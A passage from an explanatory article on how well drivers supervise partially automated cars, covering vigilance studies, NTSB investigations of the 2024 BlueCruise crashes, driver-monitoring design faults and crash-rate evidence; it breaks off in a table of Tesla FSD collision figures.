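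An earlier experiment at the same university did find a loss of alertness. In *80 MPH and out-of-the-loop* (2018), Biondi, Lohani and colleagues had 22 people drive a Tesla along 63 miles of quiet desert interstate, by hand in one direction and with Autopilot in the other. With Autopilot, the drivers took 1,068 milliseconds to respond to a buzz on the arm, compared with 879 by hand. Their heart rates were about three beats per minute lower, and videos showed some of them yawning or struggling to keep their eyes open. Even so, they did not report more mind-wandering.

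Equipment problems in the earlier experiment left only 18 drivers in the analysis of response times and 12 in the analysis of heart rate, so the later experiment deserves more weight. But the buzz also came much less often in the earlier experiment, every five minutes, because the researchers did not want it to disturb the drivers' natural alertness. In the later one it came every three to five seconds, more than 200 times in a session.

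A buzz every few seconds may keep a driver awake, much as Mackworth's telephone call and Mishler and Chen's easy questions seem to have revived their observers. If so, the standard detection-response task is a poor way to look for drowsiness, because it partly prevents it. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as drive length and traffic. A fair test would vary only the time between buzzes, on the same long, empty road.

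The length of the drive may also matter. Vasta and Biondi describe a later analysis, also of 71 drivers and four systems, in which response times did not differ overall but lengthened faster with automation as the drive went on. In another road study in their review, 30 drivers responded more slowly with automation overall, but their responses got faster over time, perhaps as they got used to it. The evidence from real roads therefore doesn't settle whether someone who has monitored for forty minutes is worse prepared for the van than someone who has just started.

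### The pooled results

The 41 studies that Vasta and Biondi combined had 1,482 participants. Nineteen took place on roads or test tracks and 22 in simulators. To combine measurements made in milliseconds, heartbeats and questionnaire points, they expressed every difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A positive number in the table means the measured value was higher with partial automation than in manual driving.

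| What the studies measured | Average difference | Margin of error (95 per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, all measures | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Workload, drivers' ratings | −0.23 | −0.49 to 0.04 |
| Workload, body and brain signals | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| Workload, second tasks | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Looking away from the road and mirrors | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Non-driving tasks, all studies | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
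| Non-driving tasks, simulators only | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Non-driving tasks, real cars only | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

Vasta and Biondi conclude that manual driving and partial automation probably impose similar workloads. The average difference is nearly zero, but it combines measures that lean in different directions. Drivers tended to rate their workload lower with automation, though this difference was not reliable, while their performance on second tasks suggested that it was slightly higher. This pattern matches the Dutch result but is weaker and comes from many more people.

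The ratings also varied between studies far more than chance would explain. By a common rule of thumb, roughly four-fifths of that variation reflects real differences between the studies. Stapel and colleagues describe two road tests with very different ratings. In one, people in a prototype carried out manoeuvres and answered an interviewer's questions. They rated their workload at 42 out of 100 with automation and 27 when driving by hand. In the other, professional drivers in a Tesla followed another car and rated their workload with automation at 19.

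Vasta and Biondi found one likely reason for the variation. In five studies, drivers had a non-driving task both with and without automation, and they rated their workload much lower with automation, by 0.58. In the twelve studies without such a task, the difference was only 0.06 and unreliable. Drivers seem to find automation a relief mainly when they are also trying to do something else. This may help explain why Young and Stanton's drivers, who had puzzles to do, reported such a large drop.

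The second-task results hardly varied beyond what chance would produce. But the average effect is small, and only two of the eight studies behind it found a reliable effect on their own. Nearly all of these measures came from the detection-response task, which does not clearly distinguish a mentally busy driver from a drowsy one.

The clearest result in the review is that drivers looked at the road and mirrors less, and at other things more, when automation was on. This held on real roads as well as in simulators, though the size of the change varied widely between studies. Vasta and Biondi counted the instrument panel among places unrelated to driving, which is debatable because a driver who glances at it to check that the system is still on is doing part of the monitoring. But drivers also looked more at other places away from the road, with a difference of 0.40, so checking the panel can't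 be the whole explanation.

Almost all of the evidence for an increase in non-driving tasks comes from three groups of simulator drivers. On real roads the increase was small and could be due to chance. Drivers may be more careful when a mistake could kill them, but they may also behave better when watched, and in most of the road studies researchers rode along or restricted phone use. There were also signs that small studies finding no effect on non-driving tasks or workload had gone unpublished, though there were no such signs for gaze. The true increase in non-driving tasks may therefore be smaller than the pooled figure.

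### When drivers decide for themselves

People may monitor an automated car well only when researchers ask them to. Banks, Eriksson and colleagues, in *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?* (2018), analysed videos of 12 people who drove a Tesla for about 40 minutes on public roads in Warwickshire, with a safety driver beside them. The instructions fell between asking for monitoring and saying nothing about it. The researchers reminded the drivers that they were responsible for the car but otherwise encouraged them to drive in whatever way felt comfortable.

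Eleven of the 12 drivers kept their hands off the wheel long enough to trigger a message asking them to hold it. The message appeared 20 times, and the driver didn't respond in seven of those cases, so the car added a warning sound. Two drivers did something unrelated to driving, and one drank coffee for about 11 seconds without appearing to watch the road.

Drivers who take their hands off the wheel may still be watching the road. In one episode, a driver didn't touch the wheel for 77 seconds and seemed to be watching the traffic the whole time, but missed the message on the instrument panel. Mistaking which mode the car is in may be more dangerous, and a driver can do it while looking straight ahead. On five occasions, four drivers made this mistake. One tried to switch Autopilot on, failed, and let go of the wheel, so for a moment nobody was steering.

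Banks and colleagues concluded that partial automation gives drivers an impossible task, and that designers should either leave drivers in control of part of the driving or remove them from it altogether. Their videos are weak evidence for such a strong conclusion, because the study had no manual drive for comparison and the drivers were taking part in an experiment on handing control back and forth, which interrupted their time with Autopilot.

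In *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) studied conditions much closer to everyday driving. They lent partially automated cars to 30 commuters in Utah for six to eight weeks, with cameras on board but no researcher. The commuters were new to the technology and used it as often as they felt comfortable. They had it on for more than 70 per cent of their time on the interstate, from the first week to the last. They used it less in heavy traffic, bad weather and roadworks.

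Drivers' habit of using automation when the road is clear makes it hard to compare automated and manual driving fairly. Suppose a commuter switches the system on when the road is clear and takes over when traffic thickens. The same person will probably text on the clear stretches and put the phone away on the crowded ones, whether or not the system is on. A researcher who compares this commuter's automated and manual driving will find more texting with automation, even if automation has no effect on texting.

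To deal with this, Cooper and colleagues picked one day a week at random and told the commuters not to use automation on that day. The result depended on which manual driving they used for comparison:

| Behaviour with automation on | Compared with manual driving the driver chose | Compared with days without automation |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of fatigue | More | No reliable difference |
| Fidgeting | More | No reliable difference |
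| All non-driving tasks together | More | No reliable difference |
| Listening to the radio | More | More |

Texting was also more common with automation than when people chose to drive manually. The comparison with days without automation is fairer, and any remaining bias probably makes automation look worse, because those days included crowded stretches where people would be less likely to yawn or text, while most of the automated driving took place on easier stretches. Automation still didn't reliably increase fatigue or non-driving tasks overall.

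These commuters fidgeted more over the weeks, and after a cautious first week they texted much more. But the researchers found no reliable sign that either increase was larger with automation than without it. The commuters may have been getting used to the borrowed car and its cameras.

The cars also gave warnings more often. All but one of the borrowed cars gave them when the driver put too little force on the wheel, so the increase is better evidence that drivers held the wheel less firmly than that they looked away from the road more.

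### Longer recordings

Vasta and Biondi summarise three of the studies in which researchers at Virginia Tech and the IIHS recorded drivers over longer periods or in similar conditions. The results don't agree very well.

Dunn and colleagues at Virginia Tech analysed two sets of recordings. In the first, 30 drivers looked away from the road more and did more tasks that needed their eyes or hands when automation was on. The second set, of 120 drivers, showed no increase in either. The researchers proposed that such differences arise because drivers are wary of the system while they learn what it can do, then come to trust it and become more willing to look away. Cooper and colleagues note that no single study has yet followed the same drivers through both phases.

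Some other results fit the idea. Noble and colleagues, also at Virginia Tech, recorded 19 drivers for up to a year. With automation on, the drivers looked away more often and for longer in total. Their longest glance away was also longer, but their average glance was not. They did not do more non-driving tasks overall, but they were more likely to browse on a phone. Reagan and colleagues, at the IIHS, recorded ten drivers for four weeks and found no overall difference in non-driving tasks. Those drivers handled their phones more with automation on, but not at first.

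Two road experiments in Vasta and Biondi's review also found that experienced users did more non-driving tasks with automation than without it, while newcomers did not. Both experiments compared different groups of people, so the experienced users may have been more interested in gadgets, or more relaxed about risk, before they tried automation.

Noble's distinction between the average glance and the longest one matters for safety because a single four-second glance can leave a driver no time to react to the van, yet barely change the average.

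Fridman and colleagues at MIT reached a more favourable conclusion after recording Tesla owners in their own cars and studying how they took control back from Autopilot. They judged that the owners had stayed vigilant enough to supervise the system, which is evidence against the claim that owners soon stop paying attention altogether.

The main limit of studying takeovers is that they usually happen when the driver has noticed something. If a driver looks down for five seconds and nothing happens, there is no takeover to study. Drivers could therefore have a high rate of good takeovers and still have many lapses that happened to do no harm. Owners who agree to have cameras in their cars may also be more careful than other owners.

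Drivers report much the same mixture. In the online questionnaire for *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, users of such cars said they monitored the car's performance most of the time. They seldom texted and hardly ever slept, but they did more non-driving tasks with the automation on than without it. People tend to understate behaviour they know is wrong, so their reports of doing more non-driving tasks are more convincing than their reports of monitoring the car and rarely texting or sleeping.

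### Drivers asleep at the wheel

News reports of Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel, including some in 2026, describe extreme failures of monitoring. Figalová and colleagues cite one from Germany, in which police chased a Tesla for 15 minutes after its driver had apparently switched on Autopilot and fallen asleep. Such cases show that a driver can sleep for a long time while the car keeps going, as we would expect from Bainbridge's argument about boring but responsible work.

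Videos of drivers asleep in automated cars don't show how often this happens. To calculate a rate, a researcher would need to know how many hours people drove with the system on and how many drivers fell asleep unnoticed. The researcher would also need a rate for ordinary cars, for comparison. A driver who falls asleep while steering by hand is likely to leave the lane within seconds, and the records may show only that the car ran off the road. A driver whose car keeps steering may stay in view for miles, long enough for other people to film it. Automation would therefore produce more videos of sleeping drivers even if it made nobody sleepier.

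### Failing to notice and ceasing to watch

A driver who is watching the road could still notice the van beyond the bend too late and hit it. So could a driver who is reading a message when the van comes into view. Both have failed to monitor, but the second had stopped trying.

Most of the workload studies concern the first driver, because the researchers asked people to monitor and usually sat in the car with them. Under those conditions, monitoring took about as much attention as driving by hand. Researchers found anywhere from no detectable loss of alertness to a noticeable loss on a long, empty road. But none of these studies measured whether people missed real hazards, because arranging hazards on a public road would have been too dangerous. In simulators, people who were trying to monitor did miss some hazards.

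In recordings of everyday driving, people look away from the road more when the car is steering, and some handle their phones more once they are used to the automation. Complacency explains this better than theories about shrinking or exhausted attention do, because a driver reading a message doesn't lack attention.

Boredom can lead to distraction. Vasta and Biondi suggest that monitoring bores drivers, who then look for something else to do to bring their workload back up to a comfortable level. On this account, drivers use their phones to relieve underload, even though doing so is more dangerous than being bored. Drivers who fall asleep don't fit neatly into either group, since few people decide to fall asleep and many were probably trying to stay awake.

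The difference also affects what we should compare monitoring with. A driver who watches the road but misses the van should be compared with an overloaded driver, because both fail despite attending to the road. If the driver is reading a message instead, the right comparison is with other people who read messages at the wheel. Those steering by hand soon feel the car drift and have to look up to correct it. Partial automation keeps the car in its lane, which prevents some crashes but also removes a reason to look up.

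## What crash investigations found

Crash investigators study real hazards that drivers failed to avoid, and some cars now record where the driver was looking. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, obtained such records for the two BlueCruise crashes of 2024, which killed three people. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) reconstructs both crashes.

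Each driver was using BlueCruise's hands-free mode in a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E. The mode works only on certain mapped motorways. Drivers can let go of the wheel but must keep watching the road, and a camera on the steering column tracks their eyes.

Neither car braked, although neither had malfunctioned. Ford designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking unnecessarily would endanger the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, still works at those speeds, but only when the radar and camera together indicate a hazard with high confidence. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems to reach that confidence for a stationary vehicle at night and at high speed. That left the driver as the main safeguard, yet the owner's manual did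 not mention the 65 mph limit.

### San Antonio: the last half-minute

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston on Interstate 10 at 75 mph, 5 mph over the limit. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the middle lane of three. Its driver, who died, had roughly four times the legal blood alcohol limit, and investigators could not find out why he had stopped.

The road was straight and lit, with little traffic, and at least some of the Honda's lights were probably on. The Ford driver had a clear line of sight for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at his speed, which is more than twice as long as the driver in the van example has.

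| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 | The car warned the driver, by sight and sound, to look at the road |
| 12 | The Honda came into the line of sight |
| 8 | The car gave the same warning again |
| 5.0 to 3.6 | He looked at the centre screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | He looked at the road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | He looked at the centre screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | He looked at the road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | He looked at the centre screen |
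| 0.2 to 0 | He looked at the road |

The car gave these warnings only after a driver had looked away for at least five continuous seconds, so he was already looking away when the Honda came into view. He must have looked up at some point after the second warning, because the warnings stopped, but in the last five seconds he watched the road for one second in total. (The NTSB elsewhere puts this at no more than 0.4 seconds, but the individual glances add up to one second.) The driver monitoring system classed him as attentive throughout those five seconds.

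His glances at the road were probably too short to show him that the Honda had stopped. At night, a driver can tell that a car ahead is stationary mainly from the growth of its image, which takes time to notice. People are also more likely to miss hazards they don't expect. In a laboratory study that the NTSB cites, people watched brief clips of road scenes, only 1 per cent of which contained a hazard. They missed 57 per cent of the hazards, even though these were sudden and obvious.

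The Ford's driver might still have saved the Honda driver's life if he had recognised the danger by the end of the first glance in the table, when the Ford was about 107 metres from the Honda. In a simulator study of manual driving, people took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond to a hazard after short glances into the car and 2 seconds after glances longer than 1.6 seconds. With hard braking, a response after 1.5 seconds would have stopped the Ford at about the Honda's bumper. A response after 2 seconds would have cut the impact speed from 75 mph to about 41 mph. In research cited by the NTSB, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was 76 per cent at 74 mph and below 1 per cent at 39 mph.

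### Why the San Antonio driver looked away

The NTSB attributed the crash to "the driver's failure to respond to the stationary vehicle ahead due to distraction". It said the distraction probably came from the navigation system and stemmed "from overreliance on the vehicle's hands-free partial automation system". The driver told police he had been following directions to a charging station.

Impairment is an unlikely explanation, since police checked him at the scene and saw no signs of intoxication. The NTSB also found no evidence that he was tired. A photograph taken by the car two seconds before impact could suggest fatigue, because it shows his head on or near the headrest, his left eye apparently closed and his right eye partly open. But the gaze record shows he was looking at the screen at that moment, and people's eyelids lower when they look down.

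The driver hadn't been monitoring for long, either. The car had been on for only 26 minutes and had switched several times between manual driving, cruise control and BlueCruise. He may have had too little to do on a quiet road, but he was not tired from a long, unbroken stretch of monitoring.

This crash could support either side of the overload debate. The automation kept the car in its lane, which let the driver look away. But he was looking for a charger, and navigation takes a driver's eyes off the road in any car. He was distracted rather than overloaded, like someone reading a message at the wheel. To know how much the automation contributed, we would need to know how he looked up directions when he steered the car himself.

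A woman driving ahead of him, without automation or cruise control, saw the Honda and changed lanes in time. This is good evidence that an attentive driver could have avoided the Honda. It doesn't show that people who steer by hand usually would have, because investigators only heard from her after someone else crashed.

The NTSB judged the Ford driver complacent partly because he knew the car well, having bought it new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. That may be right, but he would not have learned from that experience that its cruise control ignored stationary vehicles at his speed. A driver who doesn't know when a system fails can't easily judge how much checking it needs. Still, he checked the road too little on almost any assumption, looking away for five seconds twice in half a minute. He told Ford afterwards that "he was definitely paying attention to the road", and if he believed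 this, he had badly misjudged how much of it he was missing.

### Philadelphia: alcohol, speed and probably a phone

Eight days later, at 3:16 in the morning, a 23-year-old woman using BlueCruise on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia hit a Hyundai Elantra that had stopped in the left lane. The state police concluded that the Elantra's driver had stopped to help the driver of a broken-down Toyota Prius. Both men died. Her Ford was doing 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit.

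This crash is much weaker evidence about monitoring. From a hospital test hours later, the NTSB estimated that the driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, about twice the legal limit of 0.08. Another test found cannabis, but nobody recorded when the sample was taken, so it is hard to say how much the drug affected her.

The driver was probably using a phone as well. The camera recorded her facing the windscreen throughout the last five seconds, but a photograph shows her holding a dark, rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment. Investigators never got access to the phone, so they could not check whether she was using an app.

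The NTSB said the probable cause was her failure to respond because of "impairment from alcohol that may have been worsened by cannabis use" and distraction, probably from the phone. It said the distraction stemmed from "overreliance on and misuse of" the automation. It also blamed her speed and Ford's failure to make BlueCruise limit it. Ford offered cruise control that adjusts to speed limits, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it or set it to allow 20 mph over the limit.

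Boredom from monitoring can hardly explain this crash. According to the recorded data, the automation came on only 103 seconds before impact, and its hands-free mode 86 seconds before. The camera also recorded her looking away from the road at 77 mph before the automation came on, although she may have been glancing at the instruments to switch it on.

It is uncertain whether a sober, attentive driver travelling at 72 mph would have avoided the Elantra. At that speed, the driver would have had a clear view for at most about five seconds, close to the van example, and a Hyundai Genesis ahead may have blocked some of that view. The Genesis driver swerved round the stopped cars but then lost control and hit the barriers. The NTSB concluded that the Ford driver had adequate time to respond, but its reasoning relies heavily on the nearly eight seconds she would have had at 45 mph.

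A driver who was just as drunk might well have hit the Elantra in an ordinary car. Alcohol-impaired driving was involved in about 30 per cent of US traffic deaths from 2020 to 2023. Automation could still have contributed by making her more willing to drive or to use a phone. The Associated Press reported that NTSB members worried that people who have been drinking believe such systems can help them drive. If so, automation might encourage drunk driving even while it keeps some drunk drivers in their lanes, and it's impossible to tell from one crash which effect is larger.

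### Florida and Tempe

The first fatal US crash involving partial automation happened in daylight near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A lorry turned left across the path of a Tesla running Autopilot, and the car drove under its trailer without braking. In its 2017 report, the NTSB blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for being inattentive because he relied too much on automation. NHTSA estimated that the lorry should have been visible for at least seven seconds before the crash, so an attentive driver could probably have braked.

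Of the four crashes discussed here, this one is closest to Bainbridge's picture of a person with little to do. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip. According to the NTSB, the car detected force from the driver's hands on the steering wheel for a total of 25 seconds in that time. But a steering wheel sensor can't show where he was looking. The driver may have been bored, busy with something else, or watching the road and slow to understand what he saw.

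In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The operator behind the wheel was paid to monitor the car. The NTSB found in 2019 that she had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television programme, and looked up only about a second before impact. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her but never correctly predicted her path.

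The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. It also faulted Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to prevent complacency. Although the operator was paid to watch the road, the crash again resulted from a choice to look away rather than from missing a hazard while watching.

| Crash | Too little to do? | Busy with something else? | Impaired? | Could an attentive driver have avoided it? |
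|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio | Possibly, on a quiet road | Yes, navigation | No sign of it | Very probably |
| Philadelphia | Unlikely, after less than two minutes | Probably a phone | Yes, by alcohol | Probably at the speed limit, uncertain at 72 mph |
| Florida | Possibly, after 37 minutes | Unknown | No evidence of it | Probably |
| Tempe | Possibly, during routine testing | Yes, a television programme | No sign of it | Probably |

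The NTSB found overreliance or complacency in all four cases. None provides clear evidence that a driver was trying to monitor the car and failed because having too little to do had reduced their attention. At least two drivers, and probably three, were looking at something unrelated to watching for hazards.

### What investigators are likely to miss

Crash investigators would find it hard to identify a driver who was paying attention but failed to notice a hazard. In several earlier crashes, the NTSB inferred that drivers were disengaged because they had not responded to obvious hazards that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. This inference is reasonable for a particular crash, but it can't be used to determine whether attentive people monitor badly, because it is based on the assumption that an attentive driver would have responded.

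People in simulators sometimes look for a hazard and miss it. If they crashed that way on a real road, investigators might well call them inattentive. Eye recordings can reduce this problem, but they have limits. In the Philadelphia crash, the driver was apparently staring at her phone, but without the photograph she would have seemed to be watching the road.

The investigations also cover only cases where monitoring failed, so four crashes can't show how often it fails. If the San Antonio driver had looked up ten seconds earlier and changed lanes, there would have been no crash for the NTSB to investigate. Ford says its customers have driven a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise, as Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, but nobody has counted how often they stepped in successfully.

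Investigators and regulators can miss failures because manufacturers do not always know about crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. US rules require manufacturers to report certain crashes involving partial automation, but only once they know about them. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 such crashes, about 85 per cent of the national total, while Ford reported 35. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company, whereas Ford had not designed its data programmes to detect these crashes. Much of the difference may therefore come from how many crashes each company knew about.

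### The faults in Ford's driver monitoring system

Ford's driver monitoring system gave its first warning after a driver had looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. Looking back at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds restarted the count. A driver could therefore look at the screen for four seconds, glance up, and look at the screen for another four without getting a warning.

This is why the system classed the San Antonio driver as attentive in his last five seconds, even though he spent four of them looking at the screen. The NTSB calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. This estimate may be too low, because the figures for the first 25 seconds include only the long glances that set off the two warnings. Euro NCAP, a European organisation that rates car safety, expects a top-rated car to warn a driver who has looked away for a total of 10 seconds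 out of 30. It also requires a two-second look at the road before the count restarts.

In the Philadelphia crash, the weakness was in how the system judged where the driver was looking. Investigators later sat a man in a parked Mach-E, matched his position to the crash photograph and had him look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The system recorded him as looking through the windscreen, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The match was imperfect because he was three inches taller than the crash driver, but the test shows how she could have used a phone without setting off a warning.

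The system was not designed to detect drowsiness or alcohol. Ford had a separate drowsiness detector, but it relied on changes in the driver's steering, so it could not work while automation was steering, which is when underload is supposed to be a problem.

The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require driver monitoring systems that add up short glances away, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and warn drivers sooner. It asked Ford to make the same changes in new cars. These changes would correct the faults the NTSB found, but they might not have prevented the San Antonio crash, because that driver had already received two warnings in the last half-minute and looked away again after each. Trials would be needed to show whether better systems keep drivers watching, since crash reports can't.

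Other recommendations would limit the damage when drivers don't watch the road. The NTSB asked Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running, and to set tighter speed tolerances. It also asked the US transport department to write guidelines for partial automation, including maximum speeds based on what the whole system can handle. To help future investigations, it asked NHTSA to require cars to record how the automation was operating and to notify the manufacturer after a reportable crash. It repeated an earlier call for all new cars to detect alcohol impairment and prevent or limit driving by impaired drivers.

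### Ford and the NTSB chair

Ford emphasised that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", as Skores reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (2026). That is accurate, but the NTSB did find design faults. A system that works as its makers intended can still class a distracted driver as attentive.

Ford also called alcohol "a key factor in these incidents" in a statement carried by the news site ArcaMax. That is true of the Ford driver in Philadelphia, but in San Antonio the person who had been drinking was in the stopped Honda. His drinking may explain why the Honda was in the lane, but not why the Ford driver failed to see it.

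Ford says the person at the wheel must always be ready to take over. It told NHTSA that its safeguards had worked as designed and that most incidents came from inattention or misuse, according to Jacobs in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*. Ford also said that BlueCruise is safer than driving unassisted "if drivers pay attention". Even if this is true, it offers little reassurance, because Bainbridge and others warned that drivers would not keep paying attention.

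Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said at the hearing on the crashes that such systems "function primarily as convenience features rather than safety enhancements", the Associated Press reported. *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* attributes that conclusion to a 2024 IIHS study of crash rates. Homendy added that she uses adaptive cruise control in her own car but avoids automatic lane-centring because "I will get distracted".

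Homendy also cited a 2001 study in which air traffic controllers were worse at spotting conflicts between aircraft when they only monitored traffic than when they controlled it. This supports her claim that people are poor monitors. But the gap was larger when traffic was heavy and there was more to watch, which doesn't fit well with the idea that monitoring fails because there is too little to do.

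## Crash rates and the arithmetic of supervision

A partially automated car usually crashes because the automation fails, the driver misses the failure, and nothing else prevents a collision. Multiplying the frequencies of these events gives a simple model of the crash rate:

crashes per mile = f × m × s

Here f is the number of automation failures per mile, m is the chance that the driver misses one, and s is the chance that a miss ends in a crash. The numbers in the table are illustrative, based on assumed rates of one crash per ten missed failures (s = 0.1) and two crashes per million miles for people driving by hand on the same roads.

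| Miles per failure | Failures the driver misses | Crashes per million miles | Misses that would match manual driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 per cent | 1 | 2 per cent |
| 10,000 | 30 per cent | 3 | 20 per cent |
| 100,000 | 90 per cent | 0.9 | Impossible, since missing every failure gives only 1 crash |

Only the car that fails every 10,000 miles crashes more often than a car driven by hand. It fails a tenth as often as the car in the row above, but the share of failures its driver misses is thirty times as large, so it crashes three times as often.

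Drivers might well become that much less watchful. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would see a failure every month in the least reliable of these cars, about once a year in the next, and once in eight years in the best. The rarer failures are, the more reason the driver has to trust the system. But m can't rise above 100 per cent, however far f falls. With these numbers, once a car fails less than once in 50,000 miles, a driver who never looked up would still crash less often than one steering by hand. Better automation can therefore raise the crash rate for a while, but it must eventually lower it. Whether real cars go through such a period depends on how quickly m rises as failures become rarer, and nobody has measured that on the road.

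The model leaves out the severity of crashes, and it leaves out crashes that don't start with an automation failure, such as when another car runs into this one or the driver takes over unnecessarily and steers badly. It also treats m and s as independent, though a stopped lorry at night is both harder to notice and more dangerous to miss than a slow drift on an empty road. Suppose drivers miss 10 per cent of one half of the failures, and 2 per cent of those misses end in a crash, while they miss 50 per cent of the other half, and 18 per cent of those misses end in a crash. The averages are still 30 and 10 per cent, but the crash rate in the middle row rises from 3 to 4.6.

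### Putting overload on the same footing

Overload occupies only part of a person's driving. Suppose a distraction multiplies the crash rate by R and takes up a share q of the miles. The rest of the miles carry the ordinary risk, so the average rate rises by this factor:

(1 − q) + qR = 1 + q(R − 1)

Suppose R is 3, about what the 100-car study found for complex second tasks, and q is 5 per cent. If the ordinary rate is 2 crashes per million miles, the rate during the distraction is 6, but the average over all driving rises by only 10 per cent, to 2.2.

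Suppose another driver never does a second task but uses the car that fails every 10,000 miles for 40 per cent of their driving. While monitoring, this driver crashes 3 times per million miles, half the distracted driver's rate during the second task. But monitoring takes up eight times as much of this driver's driving as the second task does of the distracted driver's, so this driver's average crash rate rises by 20 per cent, to 2.4 per million miles.

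In this example, overload is twice as dangerous per mile, but monitoring adds twice as many crashes in total. Comparing a threefold risk during overload with a 20 per cent rise in the average makes monitoring seem wrongly unimportant. Comparing a 30 per cent chance of missing the hazard at the instant the automation fails with an average over miles of distracted driving has the opposite effect and exaggerates the danger of monitoring. This monitoring driver would have to miss 60 per cent of failures to crash as often per mile as the distracted driver.

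### Crash records from Nissan and BMW cars

Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* reports that Jessica Jermakian, who leads vehicle research at IIHS, said in 2026 that the institute's data showed no benefit from adaptive cruise control with lane centring, and that drivers are more likely to be distracted when using it. The main published evidence from the institute and its partner, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), comes from older Nissans and BMWs.

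HLDI compared insurance claims in 2021 (summarised in IIHS, 2024). Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8 per cent fewer claims for damage to other people's property than Rogues without them. Adding adaptive cruise control or Nissan's partial automation, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further reduction. BMWs with the warning and emergency braking had 13 per cent fewer such claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25 per cent fewer. Adding lane centring made no reliable difference.

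Cruise control may explain little of the larger BMW reduction. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) found that BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had a better emergency braking system, which used a camera as well as radar and worked over a wider range of speeds. Insurance claims also include many low-speed bumps in places where drivers rarely use partial automation, so the claims data could hide a benefit on motorways.

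Cicchino therefore looked at police-reported crashes in 17 states from 2013 to 2022, but only at two types that partial automation might prevent, those in which the car ran into the one ahead or left its lane unintentionally. The table shows the crash rates of cars with partial automation and crash avoidance systems, divided by those of cars with only the crash avoidance systems. A ratio below 1 means that the cars with partial automation had the lower crash rate.

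| Cars and type of crash | Motorways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, running into the car ahead | 0.74 (0.55 to 1.00) | 0.57 (0.41 to 0.80) |
| Nissan, leaving the lane | 0.75 (0.56 to 1.00) | 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) |
| BMW, leaving the lane | 0.89 (0.68 to 1.17) | No reliable difference |

The rate of these crashes on motorways was about a quarter lower for Nissans with partial automation, but something else about the cars or their owners probably explains much of the difference. The reduction was at least as large on slow roads, where drivers seldom use the system and where its lane centring works only behind another vehicle. Headlights may be one factor, since Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good ones, and their advantage in lane-departure crashes on motorways was largest after dark.

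These studies are weaker evidence of "no benefit" than they may seem, because nobody knew whether the automation was on when a car crashed. Cicchino cites a study in which Volvo drivers used a similar system for only 8 to 20 per cent of their motorway miles on average. If BMW drivers used theirs for 20 per cent, and it halved their crash rate when on, the formula above gives an overall ratio of 0.9. If it raised their crash rate by half, the ratio would be 1.1. The BMW result is compatible with either a benefit or a harm of this size, and the small numbers of crashes made both hard to detect.

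Automatic emergency braking doesn't have this problem, since most drivers leave it on all the time. Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking ran into the car ahead about half as often on motorways as Rogues without them, and studies of many other makes found reductions of 49 to 50 per cent. In the model, emergency braking lowers s, while partial automation lowers f but probably raises m. Drivers with emergency braking still steer and control the speed, so they have less reason to stop watching. Emergency braking has limits, especially at high speed, and it did not stop either car in the BlueCruise crashes.

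Even a very good motorway system could prevent only a small share of all crashes. Cicchino calculates that 6 per cent of police-reported crashes in the United States in 2021 were of the relevant types and happened on interstate highways. Leslie and colleagues, whom Cicchino cites, found no meaningful difference in motorway crash risk between General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise, the company's hands-free system.

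### Tesla's figures

Manufacturers have a large advantage over IIHS because they know when their systems are on. Tesla publishes the most detailed figures, for a system it calls Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Despite its name, FSD is partial automation, though it can also turn at junctions and drive on city streets.

The latest figures, which Tesla released in late October 2026, cover the previous 12 months in North America. Over 9.48 billion miles with FSD on, Teslas had 1,579 major collisions, meaning that an airbag or another restraint that can fire only once was set off. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* gives the following distances:

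| Who was driving | Miles per major collision | Major collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| FSD, with the driver monitoring | 6.01 million | 0.17 |
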